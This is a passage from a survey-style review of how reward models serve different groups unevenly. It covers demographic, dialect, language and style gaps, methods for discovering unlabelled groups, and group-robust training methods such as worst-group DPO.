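The average gap in agreement between demographic groups fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for a model based on Gemma and from 5.5 to 3.1 for one based on Llama. But accuracy averaged over four categories of a standard benchmark also fell, from 65.4% to 60.8% for the Gemma model and from 90.9% to 82.3% for the Llama model. Li and colleagues point out that a model that gave every response the same score would satisfy the first term perfectly. Unsurprisingly, then, the method weakens the model's ability to tell responses apart.

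A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that any group is better off. If agreement with two groups falls from 70% and 64% to 66% and 63%, the gap halves even though agreement has fallen for both. Li and colleagues do report that agreement improved for groups the models had served badly. Future repairs would be easier to judge if studies reported the worst group's accuracy before and after, with uncertainty intervals, rather than the gap.

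### Stereotypes and cancelling biases

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) asked whether a reward model's benchmark rank predicts how it handles social questions. They tested 27 models, 24 of which had RewardBench scores. Some of their tests have a labelled right answer, such as choosing a safe response over an unsafe one. Others only measure whether the model favours one kind of response. In StereoSet, for instance, the model scores two continuations of a text, one that repeats a stereotype and one that contradicts it.

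One popular model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, looks almost perfectly neutral on StereoSet as a whole. Converting its results to percentages shows why.

| Subject of the stereotype | Pairs | Share in which the model prefers the anti-stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All pairs | 2,123 | 49% |

The model leans against stereotypes about race and towards those about gender and profession, and the two nearly cancel in the total. The result for religion could be chance, since it rests on only 78 pairs. The preference for gender stereotypes is common among dedicated reward models (those trained to output scores, unlike policies trained with DPO). Of 16 tested, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the opposite.

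Benchmark rank predicted a model's behaviour better on some social measures than on others, and the results also depended on which models Ghazaryan and Dönmez included. In the table, 1 means the benchmark and the social measure rank the models identically, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

| Social measure | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
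| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |
| Avoiding stereotypes, all pairs | 0.14 | 0.74 |

Neither correlation for gender is statistically significant, so a high rank is little evidence that a model avoids gender stereotypes. The correlations for race and religion may not reflect quality, because they disappear when models are compared only with others built on the same family of language model. This suggests that some families both score well and avoid these stereotypes.

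Two tests for the same bias can also give different results. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B had almost no preference between male and female pronouns in sentences about occupations. But on StereoSet it preferred gender stereotypes in about two-thirds of pairs, the strongest such preference among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in detail. Yang tested seven older models and also found no common pattern on StereoSet. One model consistently preferred stereotypes, while several showed no clear preference even between sensible continuations and nonsense.

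A reward model that avoids stereotypes can also favor irrelevant text. Four of the five models scored a coherent but stereotypical continuation above an irrelevant one in 87–95% of pairs. The fifth, InternLM2-7B-Reward, avoided stereotypes most strongly but scored the irrelevant text higher in 56% of pairs. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text, that model also preferred the coherent continuation, and its overall preference for anti-stereotypes became a slight preference for stereotypes.

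The wording of an audit can matter even more when there is a right answer. On pairs of short moral scenarios, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B was 39% accurate with one prompt and 99.6% accurate with another. Audits of language models that make decisions about people are also sensitive to how they are designed. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) asked models to divide money among claimants. When the claimants visibly differed only in race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When their circumstances differed too, which disguised the comparison, it split the money equally 2% of the time, and the differences between groups were three to four times larger. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that models favoured the first candidate in a list about as much as they favoured any demographic group. An auditor should therefore try several wordings and orders before attributing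 a gap to the model.

Audits rarely follow a bias from the scores into what a trained system produces. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) did so for image reward models in *Bias at the End of the Score*. They repeatedly adjusted an image generator's random starting point to raise the score. With the reward model PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. With two other reward models, ImageReward and HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black people as white after optimisation, although the prompts didn't mention race. These results show that optimising images to raise the scores can make a bias in those scores much stronger. The size of the effect may not carry over to text, or to systems trained on the scores, because the study used image models and changed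 the generator's input instead of training it.

### Gaps between languages

Benchmarks that report accuracy by type of prompt provide clearer evidence on prompt groups, because the same response should be right for everyone. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) machine-translated RewardBench into 23 languages, removed badly translated items and tested 25 reward models. Language models used as judges lost an average of 3% compared with English, while conventional reward models and those trained with DPO lost more than 8%.

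| Reward model | Average | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (as a judge) | 83.5% | 81.9% (Persian) | 85.2% (French) |
| URM LLaMa 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 64.0% (Hebrew) | 79.8% (Spanish) |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | 70.5% | 60.5% (Greek) | 75.5% (Portuguese) |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | 68.1% | 57.5% (Persian) | 73.6% (German) |

Each language has almost 2,900 pairs, so sampling error is about one point and can't explain gaps of 15 points or more. No single language is always the worst served. URM is almost six points more accurate than BTRM on average but six points less accurate in Hebrew, so a developer who chose between them by average accuracy would pick the worse model for Hebrew speakers.

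The effect of language also depends on the type of task. URM scored 20.8 points lower in other languages than in English on ordinary chat, but only 3.4 points lower on safety. A breakdown by language alone, or by task alone, would understate how badly URM handles chat in its weakest languages.

Bad translations account for some of the loss, since Gureja and colleagues found that accuracy improved with translation quality. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), a study of language models answering questions, argues that translation errors and details of the evaluation distort comparisons between languages. In that study, GPT-5 initially appeared to do 17.6% worse in French than in English, which would be surprising for such a widely written language. Still, *mR3* (2025), which trains multilingual reward models, describes weaker performance outside English as a continuing problem and suggests that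 a shortage of reasoning data in less common languages contributes to it.

A reward model can give high scores in a language where its accuracy is low. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compared the scores that four reward models and several language-model judges gave to the same content in 23 languages, and found that lower-resource languages tended to receive higher scores. A developer who looked only at average scores could conclude that a model favours the languages in which it makes the most mistakes.

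### Gaps between topics and styles

*RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), covers six kinds of task with 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would give 25%. The best model at publication, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising answers that stay on topic but only 66.3% at checking whether answers follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". A larger model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scored 96.4% on safety and 41.9% on precise instructions.

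The benchmark averages the six tasks equally, which makes weak results on small tasks more visible. The precise-instruction task has only 160 prompts, and weighting by the number of prompts would raise the top model's average to about 89%. The highest achievable score on this task is also unusually clear. Malik and colleagues used programs to check whether each response followed the instruction, so a perfect score is possible and any shortfall is due to the model. For mathematics, the highest achievable score is at least 89.8%, which Gemini 2.5 Pro reached as a judge. The top reward model scored 77.6% on the same questions.

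People also ask for the same content in different styles. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can adapt when the prompt makes the desired style clear. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technical level and other features, and then a prompt to suit each response. For example, one response about armed robbery is a terse legal definition, and its prompt asks for precise legal wording. Another is casual and wordy, and its prompt is about explaining the crime to teenagers at a community workshop.

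*RMGAP*, by Zhou and Li, tested 24 reward models. The best ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly, and none picked the right response out of four more than 49.3% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B picked correctly 49.2% of the time, compared with an average of 78.4% on RewardBench 2. It ranked about 73% of chat and safety pairs correctly, 68% of writing pairs and 66% of reasoning pairs. Zhou and Li kept mathematical and programming answers correct in every style, so the low reasoning score concerns how the answers are presented.

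The prompt contains the information the model needs, so hidden context doesn't explain these failures. They suggest that reward models often score responses by a general standard of quality even when a user has asked for something else. The size of the problem is less certain, because language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. The researchers inspected a fifth of the tasks by hand, but they don't report human accuracy, which could serve as a ceiling.

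Small changes in wording also affected the results. When Zhou and Li rephrased a prompt twice without changing its meaning, the Skywork model kept the same ranking of all four responses in only 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model asked to rank the responses directly, was about as accurate but kept the same ranking in only 16% of cases. A user whose phrasing is unusual could therefore get worse results than someone who has the same preference but phrases it in a more common way.

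### From a gap to its cause

Every audit depends on someone naming the groups. Dividing people by several attributes at once covers more possible groups but quickly leaves too little data on each. Six age bands, ten religious categories and ten locations make 600 combinations, with an average of only 2.5 of PRISM's 1,500 participants in each. People who share a taste for short answers might be spread across all 600. Finding them requires searching for groups that nobody has labelled.

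Researchers can rarely tell what caused a gap between groups, even when they have measured it well. Li and colleagues attribute differences between demographic groups to the uneven recruitment of annotators, but they also note that developers often don't document who gave the feedback. Their best evidence that training data matter comes from two reward models built on the same language model, Mistral-7B, with different preference data. The gap by religion was 14.9 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 9.9 for Eurus-RM-7B, and the gap by location was 8.1 and 5.1 points, respectively. Their developers also trained the two models differently, so the data may not fully explain why the gaps differ.

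Ghazaryan and Dönmez's results point to the underlying language model instead, at least for stereotypes. A reward model starts from a language model trained on a large amount of text, and it may inherit preferences that no annotator expressed. The cause of the dialect results is similarly uncertain. Mire and colleagues used a dialect classifier to show that AAL is scarce in preference datasets, and they offer this as a partial explanation for the lower accuracy. But the language models may already have handled AAL less well before preference training.

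To separate these explanations, researchers could train two reward models from the same language model, adding preference pairs in AAL to one model's training data and an equal number in mainstream English to the other's. If the gap closed only for the model trained on more AAL, scarcity in the preference data would be a likely cause. If the gap stayed the same for both, the cause might be the language model itself.

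## Methods for finding groups nobody labelled

Searching the prompts and responses may reveal unlabelled groups of prompts, but finding groups of annotators usually requires several labels from each person. Several methods have recovered groups that researchers already knew about, but those were mostly kinds of prompt, rating criteria or simulated people.

### Slice discovery step by step

Slice discovery is the automatic search for coherent groups of examples, called slices, on which a model makes unusually many errors. GEORGE, an early example, clusters a classifier's features. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a fuller version for images and medical signals, and most of its steps would carry over to preference pairs.

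Domino first turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that examples with similar content lie close together. It uses models such as CLIP, which place pictures and phrases in the same space. It then combines the embeddings with the classifier's errors and clusters the result. The clustering assumes that each hidden group $S_j$ has its own typical content, correct labels and predictions, and it maximises

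$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,\big[P(y_i \mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of example $i$, $y_i$ its correct label and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's prediction. If $\gamma$ is zero, Domino clusters by content alone. If $\gamma$ is very large, it sorts examples by the type of mistake and almost ignores their content. For preference pairs, a single record of whether the reward model agreed with the annotator could replace the label and prediction.

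Domino describes a cluster by averaging its embeddings, subtracting the average embedding for the cluster's most common class, and picking the closest phrase from a list of thousands.

The last step is to confirm the group on fresh data. The search should use data held back from training because, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains, a large network fits its training examples so well that its few mistakes on them reveal little. Confirmation needs a second held-out set, and the developer should assign its examples to clusters by content alone. Domino's clusters depend partly on whether the classifier was wrong, so assigning fresh examples the same way would produce high-error clusters even if the errors were random.

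Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases in which a model did worse on a known group. In each case, the group was rare, had noisy labels, or lacked a feature the model relied on. Their method, Domino, found 36% of these groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the group's exact name in 35% of cases. On photographs, clustering a trained classifier's own features was nearly 15 points less precise than clustering general-purpose embeddings. The gap was much smaller when the model relied on a spurious correlation. In those cases, a simple rule that sorted examples by type of mistake beat Domino's clustering.

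These scores count only the top ten examples from the cluster that best matches the known group, so a tool that finds the group loses no points for also proposing a dozen meaningless clusters. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security about groups the search misses.

Later tools still have some of these problems. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) requires tuning the number of clusters by hand, then ranks the clusters because some contain only noise. The paper also argues that descriptions from a separate language model, such as those Domino produces, may not give the real reason for the errors. CB-SLICE's alternative requires a classifier that predicts named concepts before its final answer, which ordinary reward models don't do.

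### Asking a person to check

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) add a human to the search. They train a small classifier to recognise a group from a few examples, then ask a person about the examples on which the classifier is least certain. Each answer improves the classifier, which they then use to choose the next question.

The method was tested on online comments from a toxicity dataset, with features from Llama-3.1-8B. For several groups, training on 2–10% of the available group labels gave accuracy comparable to that from training on all of them. With 250 of 12,504 labels, the method was 85.8% accurate at identifying comments to which readers had reacted with "disagree". That figure is hard to judge without knowing the size of the group. If 80% of comments lay outside it, a classifier that placed every comment outside the group would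 be 80% accurate.

Some groups were much easier to find than others. A simpler classifier needed only a few hundred labels to find comments that mentioned women or Christians, but with fewer than 1,000 it barely got better at finding the "disagree" and "sad" groups. Comments about Christians share recognizable words, whereas whether a reader disagrees with a comment depends partly on the reader. Annotator groups would probably be hard to find for the same reason.

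The method needs examples to start from, so it extends a group that someone has already noticed. That could still help a developer who has seen a reward model score a few prompts in one dialect incorrectly and wants to find the rest.

### Searches of preference data and reward models

These studies do not test Domino or active slice discovery on a reward model. One obstacle is defining an error. "Incorrect" is much less clear for generated text, so *BehaviorBox* (2025) applies slice discovery to language models by looking for text on which two models perform differently. A reward model's "error" on a preference pair is a disagreement with one annotator, who may just have unusual tastes.

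*UNMASK* (2026) came closer by searching RewardBench 2, the six-part benchmark from the previous section, for surface features that predict the better response. It recovered known biases towards length and formatting, though nobody had specified them in advance. In the part about staying on topic, nine of the ten strongest features concerned form rather than particular words. In the part about precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. The search used no reward model, so it found shortcuts available in the data but did not show whether any model had learned them.

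*RewardExplainer* (2026) examined RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model that also appeared in the demographic audits. It used 50 scored pairs to identify six features that the model might be rewarding for the wrong reasons. The researchers then had GPT-4o add a suspected feature to the rejected response in a pair, changing as little else as possible, and trained reward models to keep preferring the chosen response. They report that this reduced bias. To rule out a benefit from extra data alone, they compared it with training on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

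A biased feature is a clue to a badly served group, but the researchers in these studies never hid a known prompt group to check whether a search of the reward model's errors could find it. Such a test would be the equivalent of Domino's 1,235 tests.

### Making a reward model generate its own failures

Searching existing data can't find failures on text that the data don't contain. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, therefore use a method called REFORM to generate good responses that the reward model scores too low and bad responses that it scores too high.

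To write a good response with a low score, REFORM starts with a policy trained on the preference data. At each step, the policy proposes the five likeliest next tokens (words or parts of words), and REFORM picks the token $t$ that minimises

$$r\big(x, [y_{<i}, t]\big) - \alpha \log \pi(t \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far. The first term lowers the score and the second keeps the text fluent. (The published formula has a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens.) Because the policy has learned to write good responses, the result should still be good despite its low score. For bad responses, a policy trained on reversed labels proposes the tokens, and REFORM picks those that raise the score.

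In response to a prompt about how to launch a cyberattack on a bank, REFORM produced a refusal with erratic capital letters. The reward model scored this refusal at −1.21 and a response that explained how to carry out the attack at 2.08.

Pathmanathan and Huang generated such variants for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which their earlier work had found especially influential. They added the variants that fooled the model to the training data and retrained it from scratch. They then altered the better response in test pairs by padding it or by misspelling, repeating or capitalising harmful words. The retrained models lost less accuracy than the originals on average, but not under capitalisation.

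Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second safety dataset. Both drops were within sampling error for 512 test pairs. These results came from retraining the model from scratch. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the existing model on the new pairs alone, accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%.

Pathmanathan and Huang point out that REFORM finds failures but not the reasons for them. Someone still has to work out what the examples have in common to identify a group. REFORM is also unsuited to finding annotator groups, because its standard of a good response comes from a policy trained on pooled labels. In the student-aid example, that policy would learn to leave out the grant information, so REFORM would never count a low score for a response that included it as a failure.

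### Finding what a dataset rewards

Preference labels can also show what a reward model is likely to learn. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for extracting this information without naming features in advance.

The method embeds both responses in a pair and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs its input from a few active features, then learns the main ways responses differ. Movva and colleagues used 32 features per dataset, with about four active on each pair. A language model reads five pairs where a feature is strong and describes the difference. The researchers keep the description only if it also fits other pairs where the feature is active.

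The last step is a logistic regression on the labels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the first response relative to the second, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. A positive $\beta_j$ means that annotators tend to choose the response with the feature when the lengths are equal.

Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets and concentrated on five. On these five, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a trained reward model. The features captured most of the reward model's advantage over chance on votes from Arena, the public comparison site, but less than a third of it on HH-RLHF. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen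 inactive features.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
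| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

A language model checked 10,000 pairs from each dataset for the same features so that the datasets could be compared directly. Several preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature tested. HH-RLHF annotators favoured declining unethical requests, while Arena voters voted against refusals.

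This gives some support to the earlier concern about merging datasets, such as Arena votes and safety comparisons. The reversals don't prove that the annotators have different values, though, because Reddit users and PRISM participants also respond to different prompts, and a joke may suit one conversation but not another.

In the examples behind the sustainability result, the topic was irrelevant to the request. One person asked for formal outfits and received advice on renting clothes to reduce waste. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the result, because about 75% of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could nevertheless learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who ask about it. Movva and colleagues' method can flag this risk before anyone trains a reward model.

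### Relabelling unsafe votes

Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to repair the Arena data. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest. In these pairs, voters had nearly always chosen an unsafe response over a refusal. The accuracy of a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B then rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. The paper's headline gain of 37% is this difference in percentage points. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark did not change significantly.

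The improvement is large for such a small change, but 46.2% is still far below the best reward models' scores on that part. The method identified the votes against refusals, but the repair also required the researchers to decide, on grounds outside the data, that those votes were wrong. They would have no comparable reason to overrule voters on a matter of taste, such as informal language.

### Weights for individual annotators

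The same features can show where annotators differ, if the dataset records who gave each label. Using the annotator codes in Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues let the weight on each feature vary from person to person, with mean $\beta_j$ and standard deviation $\tau_j$. The most divisive feature was prose instead of bulleted lists, with a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred prose.

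A reward model that always favoured lists would serve that 18% badly whenever format decided the choice. To adapt to them, the researchers started from the average weight for the prose feature and adjusted it for each annotator, using up to 16 of that annotator's conversations. This raised AUC on the annotator's other conversations by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it comes from one feature. The method also lets a developer personalise formatting without personalising politics.

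Without annotator codes, the regression gives only the average weight, so opposite preferences cancel out.

### Sorting people by their choices

A mixture of Bradley-Terry models looks for annotator groups directly. It assumes that there are $K$ types of annotator, each with its own reward model $r_k$, and that type $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the population. The probability of a choice by an unknown person is then

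$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big)$$

Expectation-maximisation starts with a guess, then alternates between training a reward model for each type of person and using those models to work out each person's type. Each task would be simple if the developer already had the result of the other.

In the expectation step, it estimates the probability that annotator $a$ belongs to each type. Let $p_{k,i}$ be the probability that type $k$ would have made the annotator's choice $i$. Then

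$$w_{a,k} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_i p_{k,i}}{\sum_j \pi_j \prod_i p_{j,i}}$$

In the maximisation step, the algorithm sets each share $\pi_k$ to the average of $w_{a,k}$ over annotators and retrains each $r_k$ on all the comparisons, weighting annotator $a$'s by $w_{a,k}$. It repeats the two steps until the results settle. The reward models must start out different, because identical ones would give every annotator the same weights and so stay identical.

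Suppose two types of annotator are equally common, and type 1 annotators make each observed choice with probability 0.7, while type 2 annotators make it with probability 0.4. After one label, the probability that the annotator is type 1 is $0.7/(0.7+0.4)$, or 64%. After five such labels from the same person, it is $0.7^5/(0.7^5+0.4^5)$, or 94%. If the five labels came from five different people, the probability would be 64% for each person.

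In practice, evidence accumulates more slowly, because a type 1 annotator would make the more likely choice only 70% of the time. If one of the five choices went the other way, the probability that the annotator is type 1 would be 82%, and if two did, it would be 57%. Reaching about 94% takes 15 labels on average. Pairs on which the types agree don't help tell them apart, so if the types differed on only one pair in ten, it would take about 150 labels, more than twice as many as the median annotator made in PRISM or Community Alignment.

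This helps explain why Chakraborty and colleagues perfectly sorted simulated annotators with sharply opposed preferences, while Chidambaram and colleagues had little success with only one choice from each person.

### MiCRo

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes the mixture depend on the prompt by replacing each fixed share $\pi_k$ with $\pi_k(x)$. A small network called a router computes these shares, so the mix of reward models can differ between a physics question and a request for a story. The reward models in the mixture are simple output layers, or heads, on top of one existing reward model. MiCRo trains the heads and the router together by gradient descent instead of expectation-maximisation, and it doesn't use annotator codes.

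A second stage adapts the router to a stated criterion, such as "scientific rigor", using about 50 labelled examples per criterion. For each example, it multiplies the weight of head $k$ by $p_k^{1/\tau}$, where $p_k$ is the probability that head gave to the observed choice. It then rescales the weights and trains the router to predict them. With $\tau = 1$, the new weights are those of an expectation step for a single label. Shen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001 or less, which gives nearly all the weight to whichever head predicted the label best.

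The tests used rating criteria, rather than groups of people, as the known groups. Ratings on each criterion were turned into preference pairs, then pooled without the criterion, so the same two responses could appear with opposite labels. With the best head chosen for each criterion, accuracy averaged 92.1% on the RPR dataset, compared with 65.9% for a single reward model. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 81.1% and 76.3%. Choosing the best of ten heads on 53 to 104 test pairs per criterion inflates the RPR result, but not by enough to explain a gap of 26 points.

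The individual heads separate the criteria less finely than these averages suggest. On RPR, one head was 100% accurate for clarity and 33% for creativity, while another was 9% accurate for clarity and 86% for creativity. But the ten heads fell roughly into two groups. Three did well on clarity, rigour and factual accuracy, six on creativity and storytelling, and one was in between. MiCRo found the main conflict in the data but did not separate all nine criteria.

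Shen and colleagues also varied the number of heads and found that accuracy on RPR dropped with one or five. Adding more heads than necessary did little harm in the first stage but made the router harder to adapt, and they suggest merging heads that make similar predictions.

The main limitation for annotator groups is that, without information about the user, the mixture shares depend only on the prompt. Two people who type the same question then get the same mixture, even if they want opposite answers.

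### When clusters follow the topic

A mixture can improve accuracy without finding meaningful groups. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained several mixtures on Reddit preferences from four known categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) without using the category labels. They then labelled each head with the most common category among the prompts that used it most. A head's purity is the share of its top test prompts that belong to that category.

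| Reward model | Accuracy | Categories recovered | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 70.7% | – | – |
| Plain mixture | 72.9% | 67% | 60.8% |
| MiCRo | 72.6% | 42% | 50.3% |
| Sparse mixture | 70.2% | 100% | 84.8% |

MiCRo predicted preferences better than the single model but recovered fewer than half the categories. Its router weighted every head almost equally on every prompt. Its training loss encourages this to prevent one head from dominating. The sparse mixture has the same structure but a different loss, which pushes each prompt towards a few heads, spreads prompts evenly across the heads and discourages similar predictions across heads.

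The sparse mixture was also easier to adapt. With 50 examples per criterion, its accuracy on RPR rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while MiCRo's rose by 9.4 points to 53.3%. When adapted to individual simulated users, the sparse mixture gained 2.5 points and MiCRo lost 0.9.

Its clusters are still groups of prompts. When Wang and colleagues trained a version with 20 heads on a large collection of preference datasets, the heads specialised in tasks such as competition mathematics and summarisation. This is useful for finding prompt groups, but a developer looking for annotator groups could easily misread the clusters, because a cluster of mathematics prompts may look like a group of people who like terse, exact answers.

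### Choosing a method and checking its finds

| Method | What it needs | Known groups recovered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Correct labels and good embeddings | 36% of 1,235 in images and medical signals | No test on reward models |
| Active slice discovery | A few members and a person to check others | Several groups of online comments | Someone must notice the group first |
| REFORM | Policies trained on normal and reversed labels | Not tested | Finds examples, not what they share |
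| *What's In My Human Feedback?* | Preference labels, plus annotator codes for personal weights | Not tested, but features often match annotators' explanations | Opposed groups cancel out without codes |
| Expectation-maximisation | Many labels per person | Sharply opposed simulated annotators | Always returns the chosen number of types |
| MiCRo | Preference pairs, then labelled examples of each criterion | Some rating criteria, but few prompt categories | Ignores who is asking |
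| Sparse mixture | The same as MiCRo | All four prompt categories | Clusters follow topic |

Expectation-maximisation and MiCRo both require the researcher to choose the number of types in advance, but a real population may have no natural number of types, because tastes can vary by degree. A mixture with three types would still divide people into three, which might be useful but would not show that three groups exist.

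Testing many clusters produces false positives, just as auditing many groups does. Suppose a reward model is 70% accurate on every kind of prompt, and a developer tests 200 clusters of 50 pairs each. At the usual 5% significance level, about five clusters will look significantly worse than the rest by chance. Correcting for 200 tests removes most of these false positives, but a cluster's accuracy would then have to fall below about 46% to be flagged. The developer would therefore miss most real gaps of ten percentage points.

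It is more efficient to use the search to choose which clusters to test. Reliably detecting a drop from 70% to 60% in all 200 clusters would take about 440 pairs per cluster, or 88,000 in total. If the developer tests only the five worst clusters on fresh data, about 250 pairs each are enough, or 1,250 in total.

To test whether annotator groups reflect real differences between people, a developer can shuffle the annotator codes among the labels on each prompt and repeat the search. Shuffling breaks the links among each person's choices but leaves the prompts and overall votes unchanged. If the search finds equally clear groups in the shuffled data, the original groups probably reflect topics or chance instead.

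## Training methods that protect the worst-served group

A developer who finds or suspects that a reward model serves some people badly can change its training. Better training can help one group with little harm to the others if the groups want the same things from a response, but if they want different things, a single score can only move errors from one group to another.

### How far a single score can go

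Suppose two groups of annotators disagree on 20% of preference pairs, and their choices are otherwise predictable. The model can match only one group on each disputed pair, so its accuracies for the two groups add up to at most 180%. The table shows two ways to reach that limit when the larger group supplies 90% of the data.

| On disputed pairs, the model | Larger group | Smaller group | Average |
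|---|---|---|---|
| Always sides with the larger group | 100% | 80% | 98% |
| Sides with each group half the time | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If two groups disagree on a share $d$ of pairs, worst-group accuracy cannot exceed $1 - d/2$. In this example, raising the smaller group's accuracy by ten points lowers the larger group's by ten and the average by eight. No training method can avoid this trade-off, though a developer may think it worthwhile.

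The logistic loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so a reward model trained on the worst group's loss does best by giving both responses in every disputed pair the same score, rather than siding with each group on some of the pairs. Equal scores don't push the policy toward either response, so it keeps producing each one as often as the starting model did. On the questions that divide the groups, the result may suit neither of them.

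Prompt groups usually don't conflict in this way. If the model is large enough to learn both languages, giving Hebrew more weight or data does little harm to English speakers. Similarly, GEORGE helped the worst group on Waterbirds with little loss of overall accuracy.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, combine group DRO with DPO. (The method's initials, GRPO, more often stand for an unrelated algorithm, group relative policy optimisation.) Each comparison comes with a group label, which the method adds to the prompt. It then looks for the policy with the lowest loss on its worst group:

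$$\min_\pi\; \max_g\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; D_g)$$

where $D_g$ is the data from group $g$. At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison at random and updates the weight $\alpha_g$ of the group it came from:

$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\left(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on that comparison, $\eta$ is a step size, and $N_g$ of the $N$ comparisons come from group $g$. The algorithm rescales the weights to sum to one, then updates the policy in proportion to $\alpha_g N/N_g$. A group with 10% of the data is sampled a ninth as often as a group with 90%, but each of its comparisons counts nine times as much, so the weights depend on accumulated loss rather than group size. For convex losses, Ramesh and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the best worst-group loss. Their error bound implies that halving the smallest group's share of the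 data doubles the number of steps needed for the same guarantee.

Adding the group to the prompt removes the limit on disputed pairs, because the policy can give each group a different answer. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the same policy is then ideal for both the worst-group goal and the average goal. The choice of goal still matters in practice, because a real model has limited capacity and data and may learn some groups' preferences better than others. But the method requires group labels, both in training and for each user of the finished system.

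Concentrating on the worst group can hurt everyone else, so the paper also proposes a compromise:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; D_g) + \chi \max_g \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; D_g)$$

The weights $\mu_g$ define an average over groups, and $\chi$ runs from 0 (average only) to 1 (worst group only). With five equally weighted groups and $\chi = 0.5$, the worst group has a weight of 0.6 and each of the others has 0.1. Ramesh and colleagues leave how to set $\chi$ to future work.

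The first tests of the method used 300 artificial comparisons from two groups. When the groups differed only in size, giving the smaller one a larger fixed weight worked nearly as well as the new method, much as simple rebalancing had for image classifiers. When the groups were equal in size but one was harder to learn, fixed weights made no difference, while the new method lowered the worst group's loss. In one set-up, the groups had different preferences but the model's inputs did not reveal the group. The DPO version still reduced the worst group's error, but a version with a squared loss chose worse responses for that group than ordinary training did.

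The main test used survey questions from five countries, ranging from 309 questions for China to 712 for Japan. Gemma-2B, a small language model, learned to prefer each country's most common answer to another answer picked at random. Groups 2 and 5 were the worst served before preference training. The algorithm raised their weights and lowered those of the other three groups. The worst group's loss and accuracy were both better than with ordinary training, and the gap in loss between group 1, the best served, and group 5 narrowed.

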